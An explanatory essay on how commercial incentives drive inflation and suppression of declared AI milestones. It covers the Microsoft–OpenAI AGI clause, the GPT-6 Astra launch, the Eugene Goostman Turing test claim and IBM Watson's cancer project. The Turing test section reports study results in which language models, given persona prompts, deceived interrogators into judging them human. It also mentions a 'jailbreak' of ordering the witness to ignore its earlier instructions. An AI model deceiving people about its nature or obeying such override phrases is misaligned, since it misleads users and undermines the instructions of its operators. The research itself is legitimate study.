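# Gaming and hype around declared AI milestones under commercial incentives

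## What a declared AI milestone is and who gains from it

A declared AI milestone is a public or contractual statement that an AI system has reached a named level of ability. The level may be broad, such as "artificial general intelligence" or "PhD-level", or narrow, such as a record score on a particular test. Companies announce milestones to customers and investors, prize organisers announce them when somebody wins, and researchers announce them in papers. Those who announce or dispute a milestone often stand to gain or lose money depending on whether others believe the claim.

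An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its largest investor, Microsoft, gave the two companies opposing financial interests in a declared milestone. OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and no agreed test for it exists. The share was 20 percent, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were $10 billion a year, a hypothetical figure, a verified declaration would have left OpenAI with $2 billion a year more and Microsoft with $2 billion less. Microsoft would have recovered part of that indirectly because it owned about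 27 percent of OpenAI, but it would still have lost money overall. In April 2026, the companies removed the AGI condition, and payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as OpenAI put it.

A trigger is a milestone that a contract, law or plan ties to a payment, duty or change of course. Verified AGI was a trigger in the October agreement. Inflation means declaring a milestone that has not been reached, or overstating a result. Suppression means withholding, delaying or understating evidence that a milestone has been reached. Neither term implies lying. A research team can inflate a result by misreading its own test, and a company can suppress a result by putting off the evaluation that would have revealed it.

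### Ability, evidence and announcement

A system's actual abilities, its demonstrated abilities, and the abilities someone claims for it at a press briefing can easily differ. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said, "AGI has arrived."

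A week after those announcements, the AGI Society, which lists an AGI conference and a journal among its activities, examined the evidence for them. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first finds that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold. There was plenty of evidence about Astra, including high scores in mathematics, computer use and software engineering, but other proposed components of general intelligence had not been tested on this model. The Society also identified a result that a reader could easily have credited to Astra but that belonged to a different system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's own account, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and the company had then used Astra to formalize and verify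 it.

The missing definition matters because OpenAI has used at least two. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model that works only inside a computer could meet this looser definition and fail the charter's, because it would not do economically valuable work such as nursing and plumbing. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom the Australian Computer Society (ACS) interviewed about the launch, doubts that a single test of AGI will ever exist.

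### Why a wrong date matters

Other people plan around these announcements. A government may intend to tighten export controls or start emergency consultations once AI reaches some level. A foundation may intend to move its grants from slow theoretical work to whatever helps within a year. A laboratory may have promised to add security before it trains anything past a given point, and a safety researcher may be working on a method that only makes sense for systems weaker than their overseers. An inflated claim triggers such plans too early. Money is spent, nothing happens, and people take the next announcement less seriously. Suppressing a milestone is worse for some of these plans, since they may be useless if they start six months late.

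Governments face a particular difficulty because private companies hold most of the relevant information. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that these companies' incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are based, and that the risk of miscalculation grows as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems. An inflated claim could contribute to such a miscalculation if a rival government believed it, as could a hidden capability that the rival discovered by itself. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, also predicts that commercial incentives will shape both how AI capabilities develop and the security interests that depend on them.

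### Who gains and who loses

A declared milestone brings developers customers, recruits and, above all, capital. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that Brockman's phrase had "a commercial context": OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and cheaper Chinese models were already affecting arguments about OpenAI's value. Developers lose when a milestone carries duties, because a model they rate as dangerous needs more testing and reaches fewer customers.

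Investors who already hold shares gain from an inflated claim if they can sell before the claim is discredited, and the investors who buy from them lose money.

Business partners may gain or lose from a declaration of AGI, depending on their contracts. Microsoft would have lost revenue. For Amazon, a declaration might have triggered a further investment. In early 2026, while terms were still under negotiation, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The technology news site GeekWire later examined the signed agreement in regulatory filings. The agreement obliged Amazon to pay if OpenAI listed or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, the latter with five business days' notice,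 but the definition of that event was redacted in the public copy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the hidden milestone. The remark does not fully settle the question, because a deal could require a payment when AGI is reached without stopping at that point.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon disclosed in a July 31 filing that it had invested the full amount. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) writes in *500亿美元投资都完成*, a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, that neither condition had been met by then and that Amazon agreed to pay once OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft. Still, for five months a $35 billion obligation depended partly on a milestone whose terms outsiders could not read, so they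 could not check whether it had been met.

Prize organisers gain attention when somebody wins, and their test gains standing. They lose if the win turns out to be hollow, but also if it is real, because they then have to replace the solved test. Evaluators who take fees from developers, or depend on them for early access to models, can quickly lose a client over a harsh report, though repeated lenient reports gradually damage their reputation. Regulators have little to gain from a declaration. A false one takes up scarce staff time, and they answer to the public if a real one is hidden. In both cases, they usually rely on the developer for the evidence. The press gets a better headline from a declared milestone than from a caveat. The technology writer Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, predicted on the day of the Astra launch that every headline would be Brockman's closing line.

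### When inflation and suppression pay

A small model shows how these stakes combine. Suppose a developer is considering whether to announce a milestone that its system has not reached. Let *p* be the chance that the audience believes the claim and *G* the gain if it does. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes the claim and *L* the loss on exposure. Inflation pays when

*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

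The numbers in the rest of this model are invented. If the gain is $100 million of new investment and the chance of belief is 60 percent, the left side is $60 million. If exposure would cost $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers and has a 20 percent chance of happening, the right side is $30 million. The false claim is then worth $30 million on average. It would lose money on average if the chance of exposure rose above 40 percent, because the expected cost would exceed the $60 million expected gain.

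If the investors require a tester they trust to run the system before they invest, a false claim is unlikely to pass. The chance that investors believe it drops to 10 percent, and the chance that it is exposed rises to 80 percent. The expected gain is then $10 million and the expected loss $120 million, so a developer who compares the two would not make the claim.

The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. If exposure comes after the funding round has closed and the newspapers have moved on, it might cost the developer only $50 million. The expected gain is still $60 million, so the claim is profitable even if exposure is certain. In that case, even a perfect check cannot deter the developer if it comes after the payment. The same check still works before the payment because it makes investors less likely to believe the claim. A contract that makes the developer return the money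 on exposure also helps. The developer then keeps the expected $60 million only if nobody exposes the claim, and inflation stops being profitable when the chance of exposure passes about 55 percent.

Vague wording matters because it changes *q*. Nobody can expose a false claim of AGI if the speaker never said what would make it false. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* contrasts the AGI agreement with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a natural disaster of the agreed kind happens. According to the column, other industries have learned not to mix vague agreements with large sums.

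A developer that really has reached a milestone does better to suppress the news when announcing it would trigger costs greater than the benefits. If announcing brings $40 million in sales and prestige but triggers $90 million in payments, the developer is $50 million better off staying silent.

If an inspector has a 50 percent chance of finding the hidden ability, staying silent costs the developer $45 million on average, because a developer who is caught owes the full $90 million and gets no credit for candour. That is still slightly less than the cost of announcing. Adding a $60 million penalty for concealment raises the expected cost of silence to $75 million (half of $150 million), which makes announcing the better choice. Without the penalty, inspection would be enough only if the inspector found hidden abilities more than about 56 percent of the time.

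Checking for suppression is also harder than checking for inflation. Someone checking for inflation is given a specific claim about a specific system, but someone checking for suppression has to examine systems nobody has made claims about, and needs the access to do so. The expert panel in the October 2025 agreement was a check for inflation, since its work would begin only after OpenAI declared AGI.

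The model treats each announcement as a single decision about money. It leaves out that companies make many announcements, employees leak information, and many scientists would be ashamed to put their names to a false result. Most of these factors discourage dishonesty, but competition probably encourages it, since a developer that words its claims modestly may lose funding to a rival.

### Goodhart's law

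A developer can exaggerate its progress with true claims as well as false ones. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The broader version in common use, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

Suppose a hundred-question science exam tracks scientific ability well, as long as nobody has a reason to raise the score except by building a better model. Then a large contract comes to depend on scoring 80. One team spends a year improving its model's reasoning and gains five points. Another spends a week training on close relatives of the exam questions and gains twenty. These numbers are also invented. The second team can truthfully announce a score of 80, and anyone who reruns the exam will get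 the same result. But the score no longer tracks scientific ability, which is the only thing anyone wanted it to measure.

Goodhart's law also applies to suppressing results. If a legal duty begins at a certain score or amount of training computation, that threshold becomes a target to stay under, and outsiders can learn less from a result just below it than they could before the duty existed.

### Cheap and costly statements

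Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, sets out the basic results. Every cheap-talk situation has a "babbling equilibrium", a possible outcome in which the messages carry no information. In some situations this is the only kind of outcome, such as when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. Talk can be informative when the two sides' interests at least partly overlap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject both the view that ordinary talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

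A developer raising money is close to the bad case, because it wants investors to believe in the milestone whether or not it is real. Its interests overlap more with a customer's. OpenAI also said that Astra could fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement, and a buyer can try that in an afternoon and cancel the subscription if it fails. The tax-return claim is therefore better evidence than the far grander AGI claim. An entry in the New Palgrave economics dictionary, also called *Cheap Talk*, adds that the more biased an expert is, the noisier the information they can convey, and that the listener can do better by consulting other experts or by writing a contract with the first.

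Declaring AGI is riskier when a contract attaches consequences to the declaration. A summary of CSET's research similarly describes credible signals as commitments that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to an expert panel. A large revenue stream was at stake, and a bluff would probably have led to a public rejection. That arrangement no longer applied by September 2026. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage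 from The New Stack quoted by Siegler. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, with no downside to using it.

At the same launch, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, which means that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing once it saw that the model might reach that level, and it restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. This declaration is more credible than "Welcome to the AGI era" because OpenAI gave up time and sales for it. It is hard to say how much more credible, because a reputation for dangerous power also attracts customers, and the publicity may have made up for some of what OpenAI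 lost.

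## Eugene Goostman and IBM Watson: two celebrated milestones that did not hold up

In June 2014, Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at the University of Reading in England, announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It had fooled 33 percent of the judges, above the organisers' pass mark of 30 percent, but that pass mark came from a misreading of a paper published in 1950. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The win was genuine and the test was sound, but Watson's problems began when IBM and a hospital moved it to cancer care, which the quiz had not tested.

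### What Turing proposed

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. That comparison is his criterion, and it includes no percentage or time limit.

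The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined witness takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and is off by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he notes that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine would presumably have to fake slowness and mistakes to pass as a man, so the game involved some trickery from the start.

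Several pages later, Turing wrote that he expected computers in about fifty years to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questions. He offered this as a conjecture and added that conjectures do no harm if readers can tell them from proved facts. Organisers of later contests subtracted 70 from 100 and treated the remaining 30 percent as a pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, also distinguishes Turing's criterion from his prediction.

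The pass mark is also probably much easier to reach than the criterion. Interrogators who cannot tell a person from a machine will be wrong about half the time. At the 30 percent pass mark, they still identify the machine in seven games out of ten. The two standards would be the same if men fooled interrogators in only 30 percent of the original games, but an organiser would have to run those games to find out.

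### The Loebner Prize

In 1990, Hugh Loebner and the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts launched an annual contest based on Turing's idea. Judges typed messages to hidden programs and hidden people, and the program that seemed most human won a few thousand dollars, so there was a winner every year, however poor the field. Loebner also offered $25,000 and $100,000 for programs that judges could not tell from a human, but nobody ever collected either sum.

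In the early contests, each entrant chose a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The first winner, PC Therapist, competed under the topic "whimsical conversation", where an irrelevant reply can pass for a joke, and convinced five of ten judges that it was human. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

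The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995, and entrants found other ways to control the conversation. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong views on Bill Clinton and on a lesbian couple he had welcomed to the White House the night before. Another winner from the 1990s posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island, appealing for help over the internet. A program with something urgent to talk about has to answer fewer questions, and people expect less knowledge from a stranded teenager.

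These techniques made sense given the rules. A judge with a few minutes and a handful of questions can easily miss that a program doesn't understand the conversation, so an entrant gained more from a convincing persona than from a better grasp of language. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, with the judges' votes as the target.

Warwick ran the 2008 contest at Reading. The winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges. One more judge would have brought it to 33 percent, the score that Warwick called historic six years later. Eugene Goostman also competed and fooled one judge.

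### The Royal Society event of June 2014

The 2014 contest took place at the Royal Society in London on June 7, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The judges included the actor Robert Llewellyn, who played a robot in the television comedy *Red Dwarf*. Each judge had a five-minute session with each of the five competing programs, chatting with the program and a person at the same time, for a total of 300 conversations. Goostman convinced ten of the thirty judges that it was human.

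Goostman's developers, including Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, gave it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Veselov explained that the boy could claim to know about any subject, and that his age made gaps in his knowledge reasonable. Judges could also attribute his clumsy grammar to English not being his first language.

*Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading's announcement, appeared a day later. It stated, as if Turing had set the rule, that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 percent of the time in five-minute conversations. Warwick anticipated the objection that other programs had already passed, and replied that this contest had unrestricted topics, more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, and independent verification. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, adjudicated.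 Independent adjudication can establish whether ten judges chose Goostman, but not whether ten should be enough to pass.

Ten was also the smallest passing number, since the rule required more than 30 percent and nine judges out of thirty is exactly 30 percent. With so few judges, luck plays a large part. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for ten successes in thirty runs from about 19 to 51 percent, so the result is weak evidence of whether Goostman's long-run rate was above or below the threshold. Goostman had won a similar contest in 2012, also with thirty judges, with a score of 29 percent, about one judge fewer than in the contest that was declared a milestone.

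Objections followed within days. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on Harvard's blog site, traced Goostman's methods to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that spotted keywords and repeated people's statements back to them with small changes. The post described the child persona as a built-in excuse, familiar from the Loebner Prize, and suggested that the judges knew little about chatbots. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, also disputed the claim.

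In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested a version available online. It would not say whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson could not be sure that the judges had talked to the same version. Still, a judge who asked two or three such questions would probably have needed much less than five minutes to recognize it as a machine.

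The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a program would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the loser giving $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. After the Goostman announcement, people from around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning, but he called the claim premature and published a conversation with Goostman to show why. His rejection is better evidence than a rival's would have been, because he had an incentive to accept the claim.

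Warwick's claim to a first was weak even by the 30 percent rule. PC Therapist had reached 50 percent in 1991, although on a restricted topic, and in 2011 a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59 percent of more than 1,300 votes at a festival in India, many of them from the audience. The main incentive at Reading seems to have been attention. Veselov hoped the win would raise interest in AI and chatbots. The result was inflated without false data, through a generous reading of Turing and a press office that called the chatbot a "supercomputer", a word the university later corrected.

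### A stronger result, eleven years later

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported a much more convincing pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They published a journal version with an additional experiment, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. As at the Royal Society, each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. The researchers set the bar at 50 percent, the rate at which interrogators would pick the machine as the human if they were guessing. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected 1,023 games from 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

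They also included ELIZA, to check that the interrogators were attentive enough to catch a poor imitation. They tested the large language models with two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt contained some useful facts and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The longer "persona" prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine over the real person as the human.

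| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's scores show how low the 2014 bar was. If each of thirty judges had the same 27 percent chance of choosing ELIZA as the online participants, ten or more would choose it in about three contests out of ten, and this program from the 1960s would "pass" by Reading's rule. The comparison is loose, because some participants picked ELIZA for being too rude or sarcastic to be a modern AI, and judges in 2014 would have had different expectations. Still, a pass mark needs a baseline like this, and the Reading announcement did not include one.

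Like Goostman, who was presented as a 13-year-old foreigner, GPT-4.5 had help from a persona, in its case a shy 19-year-old. Without the persona, it did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and because a machine in this test has to seem more human than the real person beside it, which simple tricks alone could not achieve. Their argument is fairly persuasive about imitation, but less so if a pass is supposed to show general intelligence, since the researchers had worked out for the model what would seem human. Bergen made much the same point in UC San Diego's news article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that takes.

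Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12 percent. Few typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as ordering the witness to ignore its earlier instructions, but those who did identified the witness correctly most often.

Five minutes might have been too short, so the additional experiment extended every game to 15 minutes, and the conversations had nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place and won 59 percent of its games with the persona prompt. LLaMa won 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. The extra time helped interrogators catch ELIZA but did not bring them above chance against the language models.

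*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also notes that the passing studies were limited to English-language tests with American participants and an elaborate prompt, and that other researchers' set-ups had given different results. In the paper's own experiment, a model also passed in Finnish, a language with far less training text.

This work may have received less notice than Goostman did, though the difference is hard to establish. One small sign is that The Week ran Rao's (2026) article, *AI has passed the Turing test*, under the label "Under The Radar". If it did receive less notice, part of the reason is probably that by 2025 many readers had chatted with a language model and already knew that it sounded human. *Who are you?* describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players facing a bot mistook it for a person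 40 percent of the time, well above the share that Reading's rule required.

The test had also lost much of its meaning as a milestone. Bergen said it increasingly measures humanlikeness, now that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. Newspapers had also already reported a first pass in 2014, so the real one may have looked like a repeat.

Commercial incentives may also have mattered, though this is a guess. Universities made both announcements, and OpenAI had little to gain from promoting the second, which concerned its model GPT-4.5. Jones said that, for the models, the Turing test is a game about lying. A company that sells an assistant to banks and schools would rather advertise its accuracy than its ability to pass as human.

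### Watson: from a quiz show to cancer care

In February 2011 Watson won at *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. The host reads out a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may respond. If the clue describes a river that flows through Vienna and Budapest, the correct response is "What is the Danube?" Many clues contain puns or indirect hints. A wrong response loses the contestant money, so a good player also has to know when not to answer.

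Watson therefore had to interpret an oddly worded sentence, find candidate answers in a large store of text, and estimate how likely the best one was to be right, all within seconds. This was a real achievement against strong opponents, in a game that IBM had not designed. But every clue arrived complete and had a short answer that the show's staff already knew.

Advice on cancer treatment has almost none of these features. The relevant facts are scattered through a patient's records, some may be missing, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. A mistake can kill the patient, yet doctors may wait months to learn whether a choice was right, and even then they cannot know what another drug would have done. Skill at finding facts in text would help with some of this work, but a quiz score could not show how much.

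The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM in 2012, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. They announced their system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, in October 2013. It was meant to apply Watson to the records of leukemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

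The project ended in September 2016. A university audit released the following January put its cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The auditors found that MD Anderson had not followed the university's procurement and contract rules. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* adds that the hospital had never put the system into use, and that nobody had updated it for the hospital's new patient records, so it could not work with current patients' data.

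The auditors reviewed purchasing, so people who sometimes cite the $62 million as proof that Watson could not do medicine go further than the audit did. Dworetzky (2017), in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*, reported that the break was attributed to the business arrangement and not to IBM's technology. The university system was also seeking new partners for similar work, and a spokeswoman told Xconomy that it would not exclude previous ones. A badly run project can fail even with good software, but after four years and $62.1 million, the hospital had no working system that could have shown whether Watson's skill carried over to medicine. The trouble with the records also illustrates how the two tasks differ, because the format of the clues does not change partway through a quiz.

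Better statistics would have helped with Goostman but not with Watson. The test at the Royal Society was weak. Its low pass mark, few judges and short chats let a program pass by playing a character designed to excuse its failures. A higher pass mark and a baseline such as ELIZA would have exposed that weakness on the day. More games of *Jeopardy!* would only have confirmed that Watson was good at the game. Watson needed a trial on the new task, for instance one in which it recommended treatments for past patients and specialists judged the recommendations without knowing their source. A hospital that makes the larger payments depend on such a trial learns whether the system works before spending most of the money, whereas the Texas audit appeared after the money had been spent.

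An earlier IBM milestone needed no such extension. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The claim was that a computer had beaten the world champion in a match, which is exactly what the match tested. That claim still holds, even though Deep Blue could do nothing else of note. Inferring from its chess that it could do hospital work would have been the same kind of leap as going from Watson's quiz win to cancer care, only more obvious.

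## How the Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause worked, 2019 to mid-2025

In July 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract under which Microsoft invested $1 billion and its rights to OpenAI's technology were to stop at AGI. Nobody could observe that milestone as directly as the result of Deep Blue's chess match. By early 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and the two companies had added a second test of AGI, based on profit.

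### The 2019 bargain

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In March 2019, it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later testified that he had never seen such a structure and found it "surprising and interesting", GeekWire reported.

When OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal, it said that it needed a lot of money for computing and that building a product to pay for it would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The term "pre-AGI" limited the deal to technology that came before AGI.

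The 36-page contract, which became public in May 2026, took its definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI had published the charter in 2018 to explain its mission. The definition was adequate for that purpose but is much less adequate for a contract, because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system might outperform people on cost but not on quality. Depending on the interpretation, the date of AGI could easily change by years.

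Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this vague clause in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. The same clause could later seem intolerable because its expected cost rises with the chance of AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that access to OpenAI's technology after AGI would be worth $50 billion to Microsoft. If AGI has a 1 percent chance of arriving during the contract, the clause costs Microsoft $500 million on average. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the average cost rises to $10 billion.

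In return, OpenAI would make Microsoft its only supplier of cloud computing, and Microsoft would build it a supercomputer, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 court ruling. Microsoft also received an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models. The AGI clause let OpenAI take commercial money while keeping the technology it cared about most. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities.

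### What the trial made public

Much of the documentary evidence about the partnership comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed against OpenAI and Altman in August 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, claimed that they had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations and that Microsoft had helped them do it. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the court released the exhibits. A catalogue on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, includes emails, text messages and a 56-paragraph statement of facts that both sides accepted.

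These documents are better evidence than anonymous briefings because most of them predate the lawsuit and so were not written to win it. But GeekWire warned that one batch of filings was a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. The exhibits also do not settle what the clause means. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Bennett and Holmes reported for the American broadcaster PBS, and the judge dismissed the case without ruling on what would count as AGI.

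The court papers are most useful for their financial details. The January 2026 ruling lists Microsoft's three main investments and the most Microsoft could get back from each.

| Date | Investment | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

The maximum returns add up to $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft put in. The same figure appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target. The memo came up during the May 2026 testimony of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

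The limit was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. According to the ruling, the increase applied only to the $60 billion from the 2023 investment, which would bring the total to $104 billion after the first increase and about $156 billion after the fourth. GeekWire reported from the testimony that the return could roughly double within four years, which would require the increase to apply to the whole $92 billion.

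### The board's declaration

In 2025, Wired described two separate determinations of AGI, the first of which was left to OpenAI's board. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had publicly said its nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the board as having sole authority. The board did not need Microsoft's consent or an outside test.

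Microsoft's remedy was to sue, and according to Windows Central, it could have accused OpenAI of acting in bad faith. Bad faith means, roughly, that the board did not honestly believe its declaration or made it for an improper reason. A judge would then have focused less on whether the system was AGI than on whether the directors sincerely thought it was. The definition of AGI was so loose that directors could sincerely reach either answer, so Microsoft would probably have needed evidence such as an internal email admitting a different motive.

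Delay would have helped OpenAI because Microsoft's access was due to run only to 2030. A lawsuit that began in 2027 could have lasted for most of the remaining time, and OpenAI could have withheld its new systems during the case unless a judge ordered otherwise.

But declaring AGI would also have been expensive for OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft for computing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping a new system to itself would bring OpenAI $40 billion if the declaration survived in court, and that a fight with Microsoft would cost it $20 billion in lost computing and investment, whoever won. If the declaration has a 40 percent chance of surviving, the expected gain is $16 billion, which is less than the $20 billion loss, so the board does better not to declare AGI. At 60 percent, the expected gain is $24 billion, so declaring AGI leaves OpenAI $4 billion ahead on average.

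OpenAI could benefit from the clause well before declaring AGI. Microsoft did not know how the board judged its chances, and would have made concessions to remove the risk. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* also points out that the power to declare AGI could give OpenAI leverage in renegotiating the contract. Anything that made a declaration look more plausible to a judge increased that leverage, whether it was a real advance or an exaggeration that people believed.

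Microsoft sold Copilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, so it wanted customers to be impressed by those models. But it also needed a future judge to find that they fell well short of AGI. Its best public position was that OpenAI's technology was excellent and that AGI was still far away, whatever its engineers privately thought.

### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion

The second determination, called "sufficient AGI", dates from 2023. According to Wired, OpenAI had to produce evidence that its models could earn investors about $100 billion. Microsoft had to agree that the evidence was good enough but could not object unreasonably.

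According to a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted by Willison, the figure was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Microsoft's own profit limits initially came to $92 billion, so Microsoft accounted for most of the figure. If the threshold for AGI followed the limits as they rose, a system that met it in 2024 might have failed to meet it in 2028 with the same capabilities. The reports give a round sum and do not establish whether it was fixed.

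Tying the test to investors' returns makes commercial sense. Microsoft was about to risk another $10 billion on a company whose board could cut off its access to the technology, and a profit test meant that the technology would at least have to be capable of repaying Microsoft before that happened. The protection was incomplete because the test depended on what the models could earn rather than what they had earned. Microsoft might have accepted a forecast of about $100 billion and then waited years to find out whether it was right.

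Delay would have helped Microsoft. If it refused to agree, OpenAI would have had to show that the refusal was unreasonable, and Microsoft would presumably have kept its access in the meantime. A forecast this large would have given Microsoft plenty to question, such as future prices, the cost of computing or the chance that a cheaper rival would take the customers.

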